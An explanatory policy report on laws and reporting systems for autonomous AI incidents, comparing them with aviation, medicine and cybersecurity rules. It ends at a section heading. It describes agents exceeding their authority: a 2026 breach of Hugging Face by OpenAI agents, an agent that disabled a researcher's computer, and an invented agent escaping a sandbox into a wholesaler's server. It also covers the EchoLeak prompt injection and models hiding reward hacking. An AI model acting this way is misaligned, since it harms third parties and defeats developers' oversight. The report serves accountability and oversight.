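# Regulatory preparedness for autonomous AI incidents: the reporting rules, the early warnings and the slow response

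## What an autonomous AI incident is and what a reporting rule must settle

An autonomous AI incident is an event in which an AI agent, without a person directing the step, acts outside the authority that people gave it and causes or risks harm. Several such events became public in 2026. The best known is the Hugging Face breach of July, when OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Laws in the European Union and some US states require AI companies to report certain incidents to a public authority. In support of such laws, LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) points out that AI companies understand the technology and its risks far better than governments do, and that companies may be reluctant to disclose serious events. Regulatory preparedness largely depends on whether a government would hear of an incident in time to act and would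 have the power to do so.

### Models, agents and their developers

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. It takes in text or other data and produces more, but it cannot open a file or send a message by itself. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal on its own. Ordinary software, which engineers call scaffolding, carries data between the model and the tools and can cause problems of its own. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because some of the error messages never reach it.

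Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the open internet and other people's computers. These agents often run on an internal model, which the developer trains, tests or uses but has not released. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general AI models. US state laws define them by computing power and, for the heavier duties, also by revenue. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, sets the thresholds at 10^26 computing operations in training and $500 million in annual revenue, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*.

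### Misuse, malfunction and exceeded authority

People often use the term "AI incident" for three different things. In misuse, a person with bad intentions uses the AI as a tool. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists one example, a $25.6 million fraud, among recent harms. A malfunction requires no bad intentions. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o overly flattering, and OpenAI could only offer a hypothesis about which changes were responsible. GPT-4o was doing its ordinary job badly, but it took no step that its developer or users had forbidden.

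An agent exceeds its authority when it takes a step that nobody requested or permitted. Ezell and colleagues mention a small case from 2024 in which Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked an agent to connect to a desktop computer on his network, then walked away and forgot about it. The agent went on to modify the system and left the computer unusable.

Autonomous incidents are harder to distinguish from cyberattacks when an attacker manipulates an agent. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant disclose confidential data without any action by the user. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out how companies should report attacks of this kind. It notes that security reporting normally assumes a malicious outsider who exploits a flaw and an operator who is harmed.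 In an autonomous incident, there may be no outsider, and the victim is a third party who may not know that anything has happened. A form designed for cyberattacks therefore fits these incidents poorly, although Pustozerova and colleagues think their scheme for describing an agent might also work for the OpenAI and Anthropic cases of 2026.

### Harm, near miss, hazard and "loss of control"

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A hazard, as Wei and Heim use the word, is a condition rather than an event. If somebody misconfigures a sandbox and leaves a hole in it, the sandbox is a hazard from that day, whether or not an agent ever finds the hole.

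Definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an AI incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definition of an AI system underlies the EU's AI Act, reserves "AI incident" for events that do actual harm. Its paper *Name it to tame it* calls an event that is only potentially harmful an "AI hazard", which includes near misses. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, and so do the editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions and found that most policy texts define incidents by actual harm. A legislature that borrows the OECD's meaning of "incident" may therefore drop near misses without debating them. Near misses are also common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the safety incidents that staff reported did no harm, and fewer than 1%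 did major harm.

SB 53 treats "loss of control" much more narrowly than the phrase suggests. The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", one of which is loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury". New York's RAISE Act adopted the same definition. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* paraphrased this as harm from "loss of control of an agent", which keeps the requirement that someone be harmed. An agent that moves through other companies' servers for a week without injuring anyone is therefore outside the clause. The phrase is also unclear about degree, because it could include or exclude a case where a developer hasn't noticed what an agent is doing but could switch it off in a second.

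### One invented case, three triggers

Every reporting rule has to settle seven matters: who must report, which models are covered, which events trigger a report, when the report is due, who receives it, what content and evidence it must include, and what the recipient may then do. An invented case helps to show why each one matters.

A frontier developer is testing an internal model's hacking skills in a sandbox, with instructions that name three target machines. The network is misconfigured, and the agent finds a route to the internet. It guesses a weak password on a furniture wholesaler's file server and opens forty files of price lists and delivery notes, but alters nothing. An engineer notices nine days later while reading the logs. No one is hurt, and the wholesaler doesn't know it happened.

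This incident is almost certainly not reportable under a harm-based trigger. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only the last is a plausible candidate here. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis of the Hugging Face breach, "property" appears to mean physical objects, so an intrusion without physical damage would create no duty on that ground. If the files had been staff medical records, the clause on fundamental rights could arguably apply. Pustozerova and colleagues likewise say that a break-in without harm does not trigger the Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems.

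An event-based trigger makes a kind of event reportable regardless of its outcome. SB 53 has one such clause, which covers a model that uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The clause probably does not apply to the invented agent, which used an open route and deceived nobody. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, goes further. It has four separate triggers, three of which require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

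If a rule listed "an agent gains access to another party's system without permission", the furniture case would be reportable once the engineer understood the log. The wording would still need care, because if the listed event were "escape from a sandbox", the developer's lawyers could reply that nothing escaped, since the sandbox had been left open. Wei and Heim describe this sort of evasion in data-breach law. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts that included the encryption key.

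A near-miss trigger depends on whether the event could have caused serious harm. In the furniture case, the agent could have wiped the firm's order book if the password also allowed deletion, but perhaps little could have followed if it allowed only reading. The developer would make that judgement first, and has reasons to conclude that serious harm was not possible. Such a trigger could also produce too many reports. One estimate in Wei and Heim puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harm events, and they warn that too low a threshold can overwhelm a system with reports of doubtful use.

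The event-based trigger looks like the best fit for agents. A developer can establish fairly quickly whether unauthorised access occurred, whereas harm may surface months later, and whether an incident could have caused harm is always open to argument. However, lawmakers have to think of the events in advance, and a broad enough list will cover trivial cases along with the serious ones.

### Who, which models, how soon, and to whom

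Only the developer knows about the furniture case, so only the developer can report it. SB 53 and the AI Act both require developers (the Act calls them providers) to report incidents. Wei and Heim argue for also taking reports from users, victims and third parties, because knowledge of AI incidents is scattered. Accepting such reports would have helped if the wholesaler's IT staff had noticed a strange login first.

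A reporting rule must specify which models it covers, including whether internal models count. SB 53's reporting clause, as reproduced on the legal reference site Counsel Stack, applies to a developer's "frontier models" and does not require that they be on the market. For other models, it only encourages reports. By contrast, the White House's 2026 framework for advanced AI has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that models cause before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. The furniture case is an incident of this kind.

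A reporting rule must set both the length of the deadline and when it starts. SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. For high-risk systems, the AI Act allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 otherwise. If the furniture case were reportable in California, the developer would have until day 24 after the intrusion. The FRONTIER bill's 72 hours would end on day 12 if they also run from discovery. If an automated monitor had flagged the odd traffic on day one but nobody had read the alert, the developer could choose which date counted as discovery unless the rule defined the term.

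Reports under SB 53 go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). In the EU they go to national authorities or, for the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. According to Wei and Heim, a regulator can hold companies accountable by imposing penalties, but companies and their staff may trust an agency without that power more and tell it more. Possible responses to a report range from sharing the information with others in the field to publication, audits and enforcement. In the furniture case, the most useful response might be to phone the wholesaler, but a rule that sends the report to a government office does not guarantee that anyone will make the call.

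### Evidence, and why agents make it scarce

An initial report can be brief. SB 53 lets developers amend theirs as they learn more, and the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* lists 29 criteria for a full account. Meeting those criteria depends on what records the developer kept. Ezell and colleagues separate the information that belongs in the report from the more sensitive material that a developer should keep and show to investigators on request.

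They start with activity logs, which record every input and output of the model and of each piece of scaffolding, with timestamps. The logs include the instructions, the pages and files the agent read, its actions, and its reasoning trace, which is the text a model produces while working through a problem. In the furniture case, the logs would show whether the agent's input included the list of permitted targets when it tried the password. They would also contain the wholesaler's files, so the report should include a redacted version of the logs.

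Investigators also need system documentation: the exact version of the model, a record of recent changes to its training and scaffolding, and run-time settings such as the random seed. In severe cases they may need access to the model itself to re-run the event. Finally, they need to know which tools the agent had, what the tools allowed, how the agent obtained its credentials, and what state each tool was in before and after the event. A near-miss trigger is unworkable without this information about tools, because nobody can tell what an agent could have done unless they know its permissions.

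Much of this may be missing or misleading. In 2025, Anthropic by default stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers the option of having nothing stored. If a developer kept its own test logs for only 30 days, little would be left to study if an intrusion was discovered in week six. Reasoning traces can mislead because they do not always match the process that produced the action. Ezell and colleagues also cite a finding that penalising models for reasoning about reward hacking (cheating on the measure used to score their work) can lead them to hide undesirable behaviour. When the researchers applied their framework to EchoLeak using only public information, they could name likely causes but could not determine why the assistant had complied.

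A developer has to detect an incident before it can report it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered production incidents of all kinds, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often a developer's monitoring would miss a straying agent. Sidhu and colleagues discuss monitoring after deployment but not during testing, when the invented case happens.

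Pustozerova and colleagues explain why incidents are harder to reconstruct for agents than for a chatbot. A chatbot's error may involve only one question and one answer, while an agent's incident is a trajectory, a long series of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory changes, sometimes spread over several agents whose clocks are out of sync. The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, kept for at least six months, but it doesn't specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation between agents. Six months may also be too short if an attacker gradually plants instructions in an agent's memory.

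The same gaps make attribution difficult. An agent may act under a user's identity or its own, and without a record of which, an investigator cannot tell a permitted login from an intrusion. The wholesaler can see that the password was correct, but not whether a person or an agent entered it. Sometimes no single component is at fault, because each worked as intended and the failure arose from their interaction. Agents can also cross borders during a single task, and Pustozerova and colleagues consider it an open question which country's rules then apply. They consider the reliability of the logs uncertain too, since an agent that is wrongly programmed or under an attacker's influence may alter the records of what it did. They therefore want the full context kept in tamper-proof storage, but concede that nobody yet knows how to do this efficiently at the volume that agents produce.

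## Before 2025: reporting systems in other industries and the first attempts for AI

Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had to decide which incidents to report, how soon and to whom long before AI companies did. The first people to propose incident reporting for AI borrowed from all three.

### Aviation: near misses and crashes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly cleared the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no channel existed for passing the warning to other airlines. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, created such a channel, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and had NASA run it.

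A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who has made or seen a mistake can report it to NASA. NASA's analysts may phone the person for more information. They then remove names and other identifying details, add the report to a database and send out alerts about hazards. The FAA doesn't learn who wrote the report. If it finds out about the mistake some other way, it waives the fine or licence suspension as long as the person reported within ten days and broke the rule inadvertently. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

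Convergence Analysis (2024), a research group that reviewed AI regulation in the US, the EU and China, credits this system with drastically reducing the fatality rate in US aviation, and attributes its success to confidentiality and the absence of punishment. The size of the effect is hard to establish because, after the 1974 crash, the FAA also made airlines install devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, and these must account for some of the improvement. The regulator also gives up some of its power to punish in order to learn more. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports about a runway may only mean that pilots have started talking about it.

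Confidentiality would be harder to provide in AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same approach, so an anonymous report could have come from any of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a report about an agent that escaped a certain kind of test might identify the company, perhaps even the team. Still, in 2024 Convergence Analysis considered the lack of any such system for AI a substantial gap. It suggested that an organisation without regulatory powers should collect confidential reports, run its own safety evaluations and publish advice on good practice.

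Airlines report crashes to a different body, the National Transportation Safety Board. They must notify the board immediately of any accident and of certain listed events, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure, even if no one is hurt. This kind of event-based trigger seems to suit AI agents. The airline must also preserve the wreckage and the flight recorders until investigators take charge of them.

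The National Transportation Safety Board determines the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, which the FAA can decline. It cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, which left it free to criticise the regulator as well as the airline. Litigants cannot use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less reason to fight over its wording. Investigators depend on the manufacturer's engineers, who understand the aircraft best but whose employer has the most to lose. Investigators of AI incidents would depend on the developer even more, because there may be no outside specialists in a model that it has never released. They would also lack an equivalent of the flight recorder, which US rules require airliners to carry. Without a recorder, an air accident investigator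 may have little more than wreckage to go on.

### Medicines, vaccines and devices

Medical regulators look for faint patterns across large numbers of reports. In the US, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System since 1990. Anyone can send in a report, but doctors must report certain listed reactions and manufacturers must report every reaction they hear of. The person reporting has to show only that the illness came after the vaccine, not that the vaccine caused it.

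The low bar for reporting helped expose a vaccine's side effect in 1999. The system had received 15 reports of infants with a dangerous folding of the bowel after a new rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield. In July, the CDC recommended that doctors stop using it. Further studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. The 15 reports alone could not prove the link, but they gave epidemiologists a specific risk to check against hospital records and vaccination counts.

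Because the bar for reporting is low, the vaccine database includes many coincidences. When millions of people receive a vaccine, some will have heart attacks the following week for unrelated reasons, and campaigners regularly present the raw totals of reported deaths as deaths that vaccines caused. Many real reactions also go unreported, so a regulator can't calculate the rate of reactions from the reports alone. AI incident counts have the same weakness, because hardly anyone outside the companies knows how many hours agents run or on what tasks.

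The reporting rules for medical devices come closest to a working near-miss trigger. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), which surveys existing rules, explains that a manufacturer must report to the FDA when it learns that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the same malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. User error does not exempt the manufacturer from reporting. The manufacturer makes the first judgement, as an AI developer would, but judging the likely result of a repeat is a narrower task than judging whether the original event could have been serious. If an AI agent guessed a password and read some price lists, the developer would similarly have to ask what is likely to happen the next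 time an agent gets out with a working password, and it would be harder to defend an answer of "nothing much".

### Cyberattacks: a US law still waiting for its rule

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the US federal agency that helps companies and public bodies defend their computer systems. In 2024 it proposed a rule to implement CIRCIA, a law that will require operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, to report cyberattacks. CISA counts more than three dozen existing federal reporting requirements, and every state has a law on data breaches, but no single agency could see all the attacks on critical infrastructure. Rules that protect national security tend to have short deadlines and send reports to a federal agency, while privacy rules often require the company to tell the people whose data it lost.

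Several attacks in quick succession persuaded Congress to act. The SolarWinds hack, which came to light in December 2020, had given hackers backed by the Russian government access to nine federal agencies for most of that year, according to The Hill's *Senators roll out bill giving organizations 24 hours to report ransomware attack*. In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company shut down more than 5,500 miles of pipeline, and parts of the East Coast ran short of petrol. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Policy*, CISA's acting director told a Senate hearing on 11 May that Colonial had not immediately disclosed the attack or its technical details to his agency, and that prompt disclosure might have helped to prevent similar attacks on others. Ransomware attacks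 on the meat producer JBS and the software company Kaseya followed within weeks.

President Biden signed CIRCIA on 15 March 2022, about ten months after the pipeline attack. A covered company must report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The 72 hours start before the company is certain, so it can't wait for its investigators to finish, though lawyers can still dispute when its belief became reasonable. The company must update its report if it learns substantial new information. In return, the law gives some protection from liability over the report and exempts it from public disclosure. If a company doesn't report, CISA can request the information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

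None of this is in force yet. Congress left CISA to define which companies and incidents the law covers, and gave it until March 2024 to propose a rule and a further 18 months from publication to finish it. The proposal appeared in the *Federal Register* on 4 April 2024, so the final rule was due in October 2025. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that CISA missed this deadline and set a new target of May 2026. It planned public meetings for the spring, postponed them when its parent department's funding lapsed, and held them in June with more than 1,200 participants. CISA then moved the target to September, missed it again, and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still under review on 11 November, more than four and a half years after Biden signed the law, according to MeriTalk's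 *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

Much of the delay came from a dispute about scope. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover 316,244 organisations, which would submit 210,525 reports by 2033, at a total cost of $2.6 billion to industry and government. Companies would spend the most on becoming familiar with the rule, followed by keeping the required records and then reporting. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists the objections that the rule covered too many companies, overlapped with other rules, asked for sensitive information and would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents. CISA argued that it needs plenty of reports from every sector to recognise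 a campaign early and warn the next target.

The cost argument is weaker for frontier AI, where a rule might apply to a dozen companies. The delay is a more useful precedent. Congress set the 72-hour deadline in the law itself, but a deadline has no effect until somebody defines what must be reported. CISA had to negotiate that definition with a large part of the US economy.

CIRCIA also requires the company that was attacked to file the report. This makes sense for ransomware, because the victim finds out at once and the attacker has no reason to report it. The requirement would be useless in a case like the furniture wholesaler's, where the victim doesn't know about the break-in.

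### Public records of AI incidents

Volunteers and researchers began to record AI incidents before any government required it. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020. Anyone can submit a link to a news article or other public document. Editors decide whether it describes a harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part, and whether it belongs to an incident already on file. Sidhu and colleagues note that the site ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions.

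AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public and covers controversies more broadly. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor relies on software to scan reputable news media, pick out articles that seem to describe AI incidents or hazards, and group those about the same event.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023. This growth in reported incidents is a poor measure of how often AI systems fail, because journalists write more about AI than they used to and the time volunteers have varies from year to year. Totals from the three collections can't be compared either, since each uses its own definition. Sidhu and colleagues add that nobody has settled when one incident ends and another begins. If the same chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to a thousand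 people, a database could record one incident or a thousand. The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes, on the reasonable view that people will classify the same event differently, but its editors have not applied any of them to the whole collection.

For autonomous incidents, the greater problem is that the databases depend on public information. An AI product that insults its customers will reach the newspapers because the customers will complain. When an agent gets out of a test environment, the only people who know may be a few engineers under confidentiality agreements. AIAAIC counts an event only if it "becomes public". The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but its editors can't record one without a public document to cite, and Convergence Analysis points out that developers have no obligation to contribute. The public heard about the agent that ruined Buck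 Shlegeris's desktop computer in 2024 because Shlegeris chose to tell the story, and a company has less reason to be so open about its own flagship model.

Many industries where accidents can be catastrophic routinely collect reports of near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Existing AI incident databases are useful for tracking scams, faulty products and biased decisions. But a regulator who used them to judge whether developers were losing control of their agents would find few relevant reports, and might wrongly conclude that the problem was rare.

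### Executive Order 14110: reports on training and tests

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the US government's first attempt to get information from inside AI laboratories. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president require information from industry, to make developers of the most powerful models report to the Department of Commerce. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53, and set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

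Developers had to describe their training plans and how they protected the model from theft, and say who held its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. Until official testing guidance existed, the order itself listed topics for these results to cover, including whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or replicate itself. Officials were therefore asking about some of the abilities behind the 2026 incidents nearly three years before they happened.

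The order required developers to give the government the results of tests, such as those of a model's hacking skills, but it had no general requirement to report incidents. If a model broke into somebody else's server during such a test, the order did not separately require the developer to report the break-in or set a deadline for doing so. Whether to mention it alongside the results was largely up to the company. The order addressed incidents only in particular fields, and Convergence Analysis found two such instructions. The health department was to consider a central record of clinical errors that AI caused in hospitals, and the Department of Homeland Security was to collect reports of AI-related theft of intellectual property.

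In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finished the rule. A president can quickly issue an executive order, or revoke a predecessor's, because neither step needs a vote in Congress.

### SB 1047: autonomous behaviour in a bill that failed

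While the federal order was in force, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that did require developers to report incidents. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced it in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and to some expensive modifications of them. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. The state Attorney General could have sued them over violations.

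The bill also required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. It defined four kinds of incident. The first was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The others were the theft, escape or malicious use of a model's weights; a critical failure of technical or administrative controls; and unauthorised use of a model to cause or enable critical harm. So in 2024 a US legislature had already voted to require reports of AI agents acting on their own.

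Under all four branches, the event had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from certain weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model's own criminal conduct; or something comparably grave. Because no one had to be hurt, the clause was much wider than the "loss of control" clause that California enacted a year later in SB 53. But a developer could have disputed at length whether an event had "demonstrably" increased the risk.

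In the furniture case, the agent acted autonomously, and nobody had asked it to open the wholesaler's files. But the engineer who set up the test had asked it to hack, and the bill left unclear whether an engineer running a test counts as a "user". The developer's lawyers could also argue that opening forty files of price lists didn't increase the risk of a mass-casualty event. The Attorney General would answer that the controls on a model with hacking skills had failed, and that the next target might be a hospital. The Attorney General seems to have the better argument, but could have made it only if the developer had reported the case. Keeping the model internal would not have excused the developer, since the bill defined a covered model by how it was trained, whether or not it was released.

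Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to its threshold, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading, but he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

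Wiener replied that the veto left companies free to build an extremely powerful technology without binding restrictions, when Congress could not legislate and voluntary promises could not be enforced. He found the governor's criticisms contradictory because they faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis, because leading AI researchers had helped write it.

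Newsom's objection to size thresholds was fair, at least for the bill's more expensive duties. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, audits and liability that depend on size will burden some developers and miss others. The objection is weaker against the reporting clause, which his veto message did not criticise. Reporting costs much less than an annual audit, and the government would learn more from the largest developers' reports than from no reports at all. Reports would also have supplied some of the empirical evidence that he found missing. The clause failed because it was part of a bill whose other duties were far more contentious.

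When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on what to do instead. One of its three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report gives a prominent place to incident reporting, which it calls adverse event reporting, a term from medicine. Bommasani and colleagues argue that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious failure, so the state needs to know what goes wrong in practice. They add that existing regulators may already have the powers to deal with much of it. Their position on evidence is close to Wiener's. They want lawmakers to use predictions, simulations and the history of other industries as well as harms that have already occurred.

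Their principle on reporting, however, concerns the effects of AI after deployment. Drug companies similarly report what happens to patients once a medicine is on sale, but they have separate rules for reactions during clinical trials. An AI agent that leaves its sandbox is more like a trial that has harmed somebody outside the hospital, and a reporting system that starts at deployment would not record it.

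## The European Union, 2024 to 2026: a reporting duty built on a definition of harm

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, while California was still debating SB 1047. According to Wei and Heim, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. The EU had a reporting law before the incidents of 2026, but its wording leaves it doubtful whether developers had to report most of them.

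### Two duties and a postponement

The Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, and AI that serves as a safety component in products like medical devices. Article 55(1)(c) covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning dangers that come with the most capable models and can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. An agent that escapes a test environment will usually run on such a model and will rarely be a high-risk system, so Article 55 is the relevant one for most autonomous incidents.

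*Article 73*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a provider to report as soon as it has established that its system caused a serious incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The outer limits of two, ten and 15 days run from when the provider or, where applicable, its customer becomes aware of the incident. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has told the authorities. This restriction resembles the airline's duty to preserve the wreckage. The national authority must notify the Commission immediately and has seven days to take appropriate measures.

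*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the reporting duty for models in one sentence. Providers must keep records of any serious incident and of what they could do to correct it, and must report what is relevant "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The sentence sets no deadline in days and does not forbid altering the model before investigators see it. EU data protection law also requires data breaches to be reported "without undue delay", but adds a target of 72 hours.

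Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, although the Commission could not enforce it for the first year, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A developer that hid a serious incident in spring 2026 would have broken the law, but the AI Office could not yet have demanded its documents or fined it.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

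The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still lists it as applicable from 2 August 2026. This probably makes no practical difference, because the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed part, and a provider can hardly owe a report on a high-risk system before those rules apply. The detailed reporting duty therefore has no effect yet, and the duty currently in force is set out in a single sentence.

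The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards for high-risk systems and to delays in setting up the national bodies that would supervise those systems. The lack of standards doesn't justify delaying incident reporting very well, because a company may need a standard to prove that its risk management is adequate but doesn't need one to tell an authority that somebody has died. The lack of supervisors is a better reason, since companies need an authority to report to. As with SB 1047, a fairly inexpensive reporting duty was treated the same way as the more expensive duties around it.

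### Four harms, and a definition written for systems

Both duties depend on the term "serious incident". Point 49 of *Article 3*, on the European Commission's website, defines it as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment.

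The infrastructure clause covers only disruption that is both serious and irreversible. Colonial Pipeline restarted its pipeline within a week of the 2021 attack. If an AI agent had caused that shutdown, its developer could have argued that the clause did not apply because the disruption was reversible.

The clause on fundamental rights has the opposite problem, because it is the only one of the four without the word "serious". Read literally, it covers any infringement, however small. If an agent opens a spreadsheet of customers' names on someone else's server, its developer may well be involved in a breach of data protection law and would then have to report a trivial event. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that before a developer can use this clause as a trigger, it has to map every relevant obligation, work out what would infringe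 each one and find signs of it in its own data.

Lawyers complained about the wording early on. DLA Piper (2025) noted that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague, and that industry had criticised them for causing confusion. The legal article *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* asks how companies could apply the seriousness threshold consistently, given that the whole procedure depends on it.

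The final definition excludes near misses, which the Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had included. The proposal covered any incident that "leads, might have led or might lead" to one of the listed harms, but the final text kept only "leads". If an agent classed as a high-risk system gained control of a hospital's network and, by luck, did nothing with it, the incident would probably have been reportable under the 2021 wording. Under the final wording, it would be reportable only if the break-in itself infringed a fundamental-rights obligation.

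The 2021 proposal also explains why the definition refers to systems. It regulated AI by purpose, and models with no particular purpose hardly featured in it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of the negotiations, and legislators then added a chapter on general-purpose models. They required providers of these models to report serious incidents, but the definition of a serious incident still referred to "an AI system". The Act distinguishes models from systems, treating a model as a component that a company integrates into a system.

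When a developer connects its own model to a browser and a command line for a test, the combination is plausibly an AI system, and the definition can apply. The definition is harder to apply when another company has built the system. Suppose a bank builds an agent on a developer's model and the agent deletes a customer's records. The bank sees the harm, but Article 55 puts the duty to report on the developer, which sees at most some unusual requests to its model. The definition does not cover the theft of a model's weights at all, because the thieves have copied a file and no AI system has malfunctioned, even though such a theft is among the most serious things that could happen to a frontier developer.

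Gomez and colleagues tested criteria for escalating AI incidents on ten cases, some real and some constructed. They conclude that the EU's definition mostly covers incidents only after they cause harm, which the developer is badly placed to see because it occurs outside its own systems. They prefer the approach of the World Health Organization, whose rules oblige countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Their own framework takes the same approach to a short list of events, including the theft or escape of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over its model.

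Another model for the EU is DORA, its own law on digital resilience in finance, which sets numerical thresholds. For IT failures, these include more than 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours and costs of more than €100,000. With numerical thresholds, companies don't have to argue about the word "serious", but such thresholds suit autonomous incidents less well than the smallpox rule does. An agent's intrusion may affect one client, last ten minutes and cost nothing, and still be the first sign that a developer's controls don't work.

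### What the Code of Practice adds

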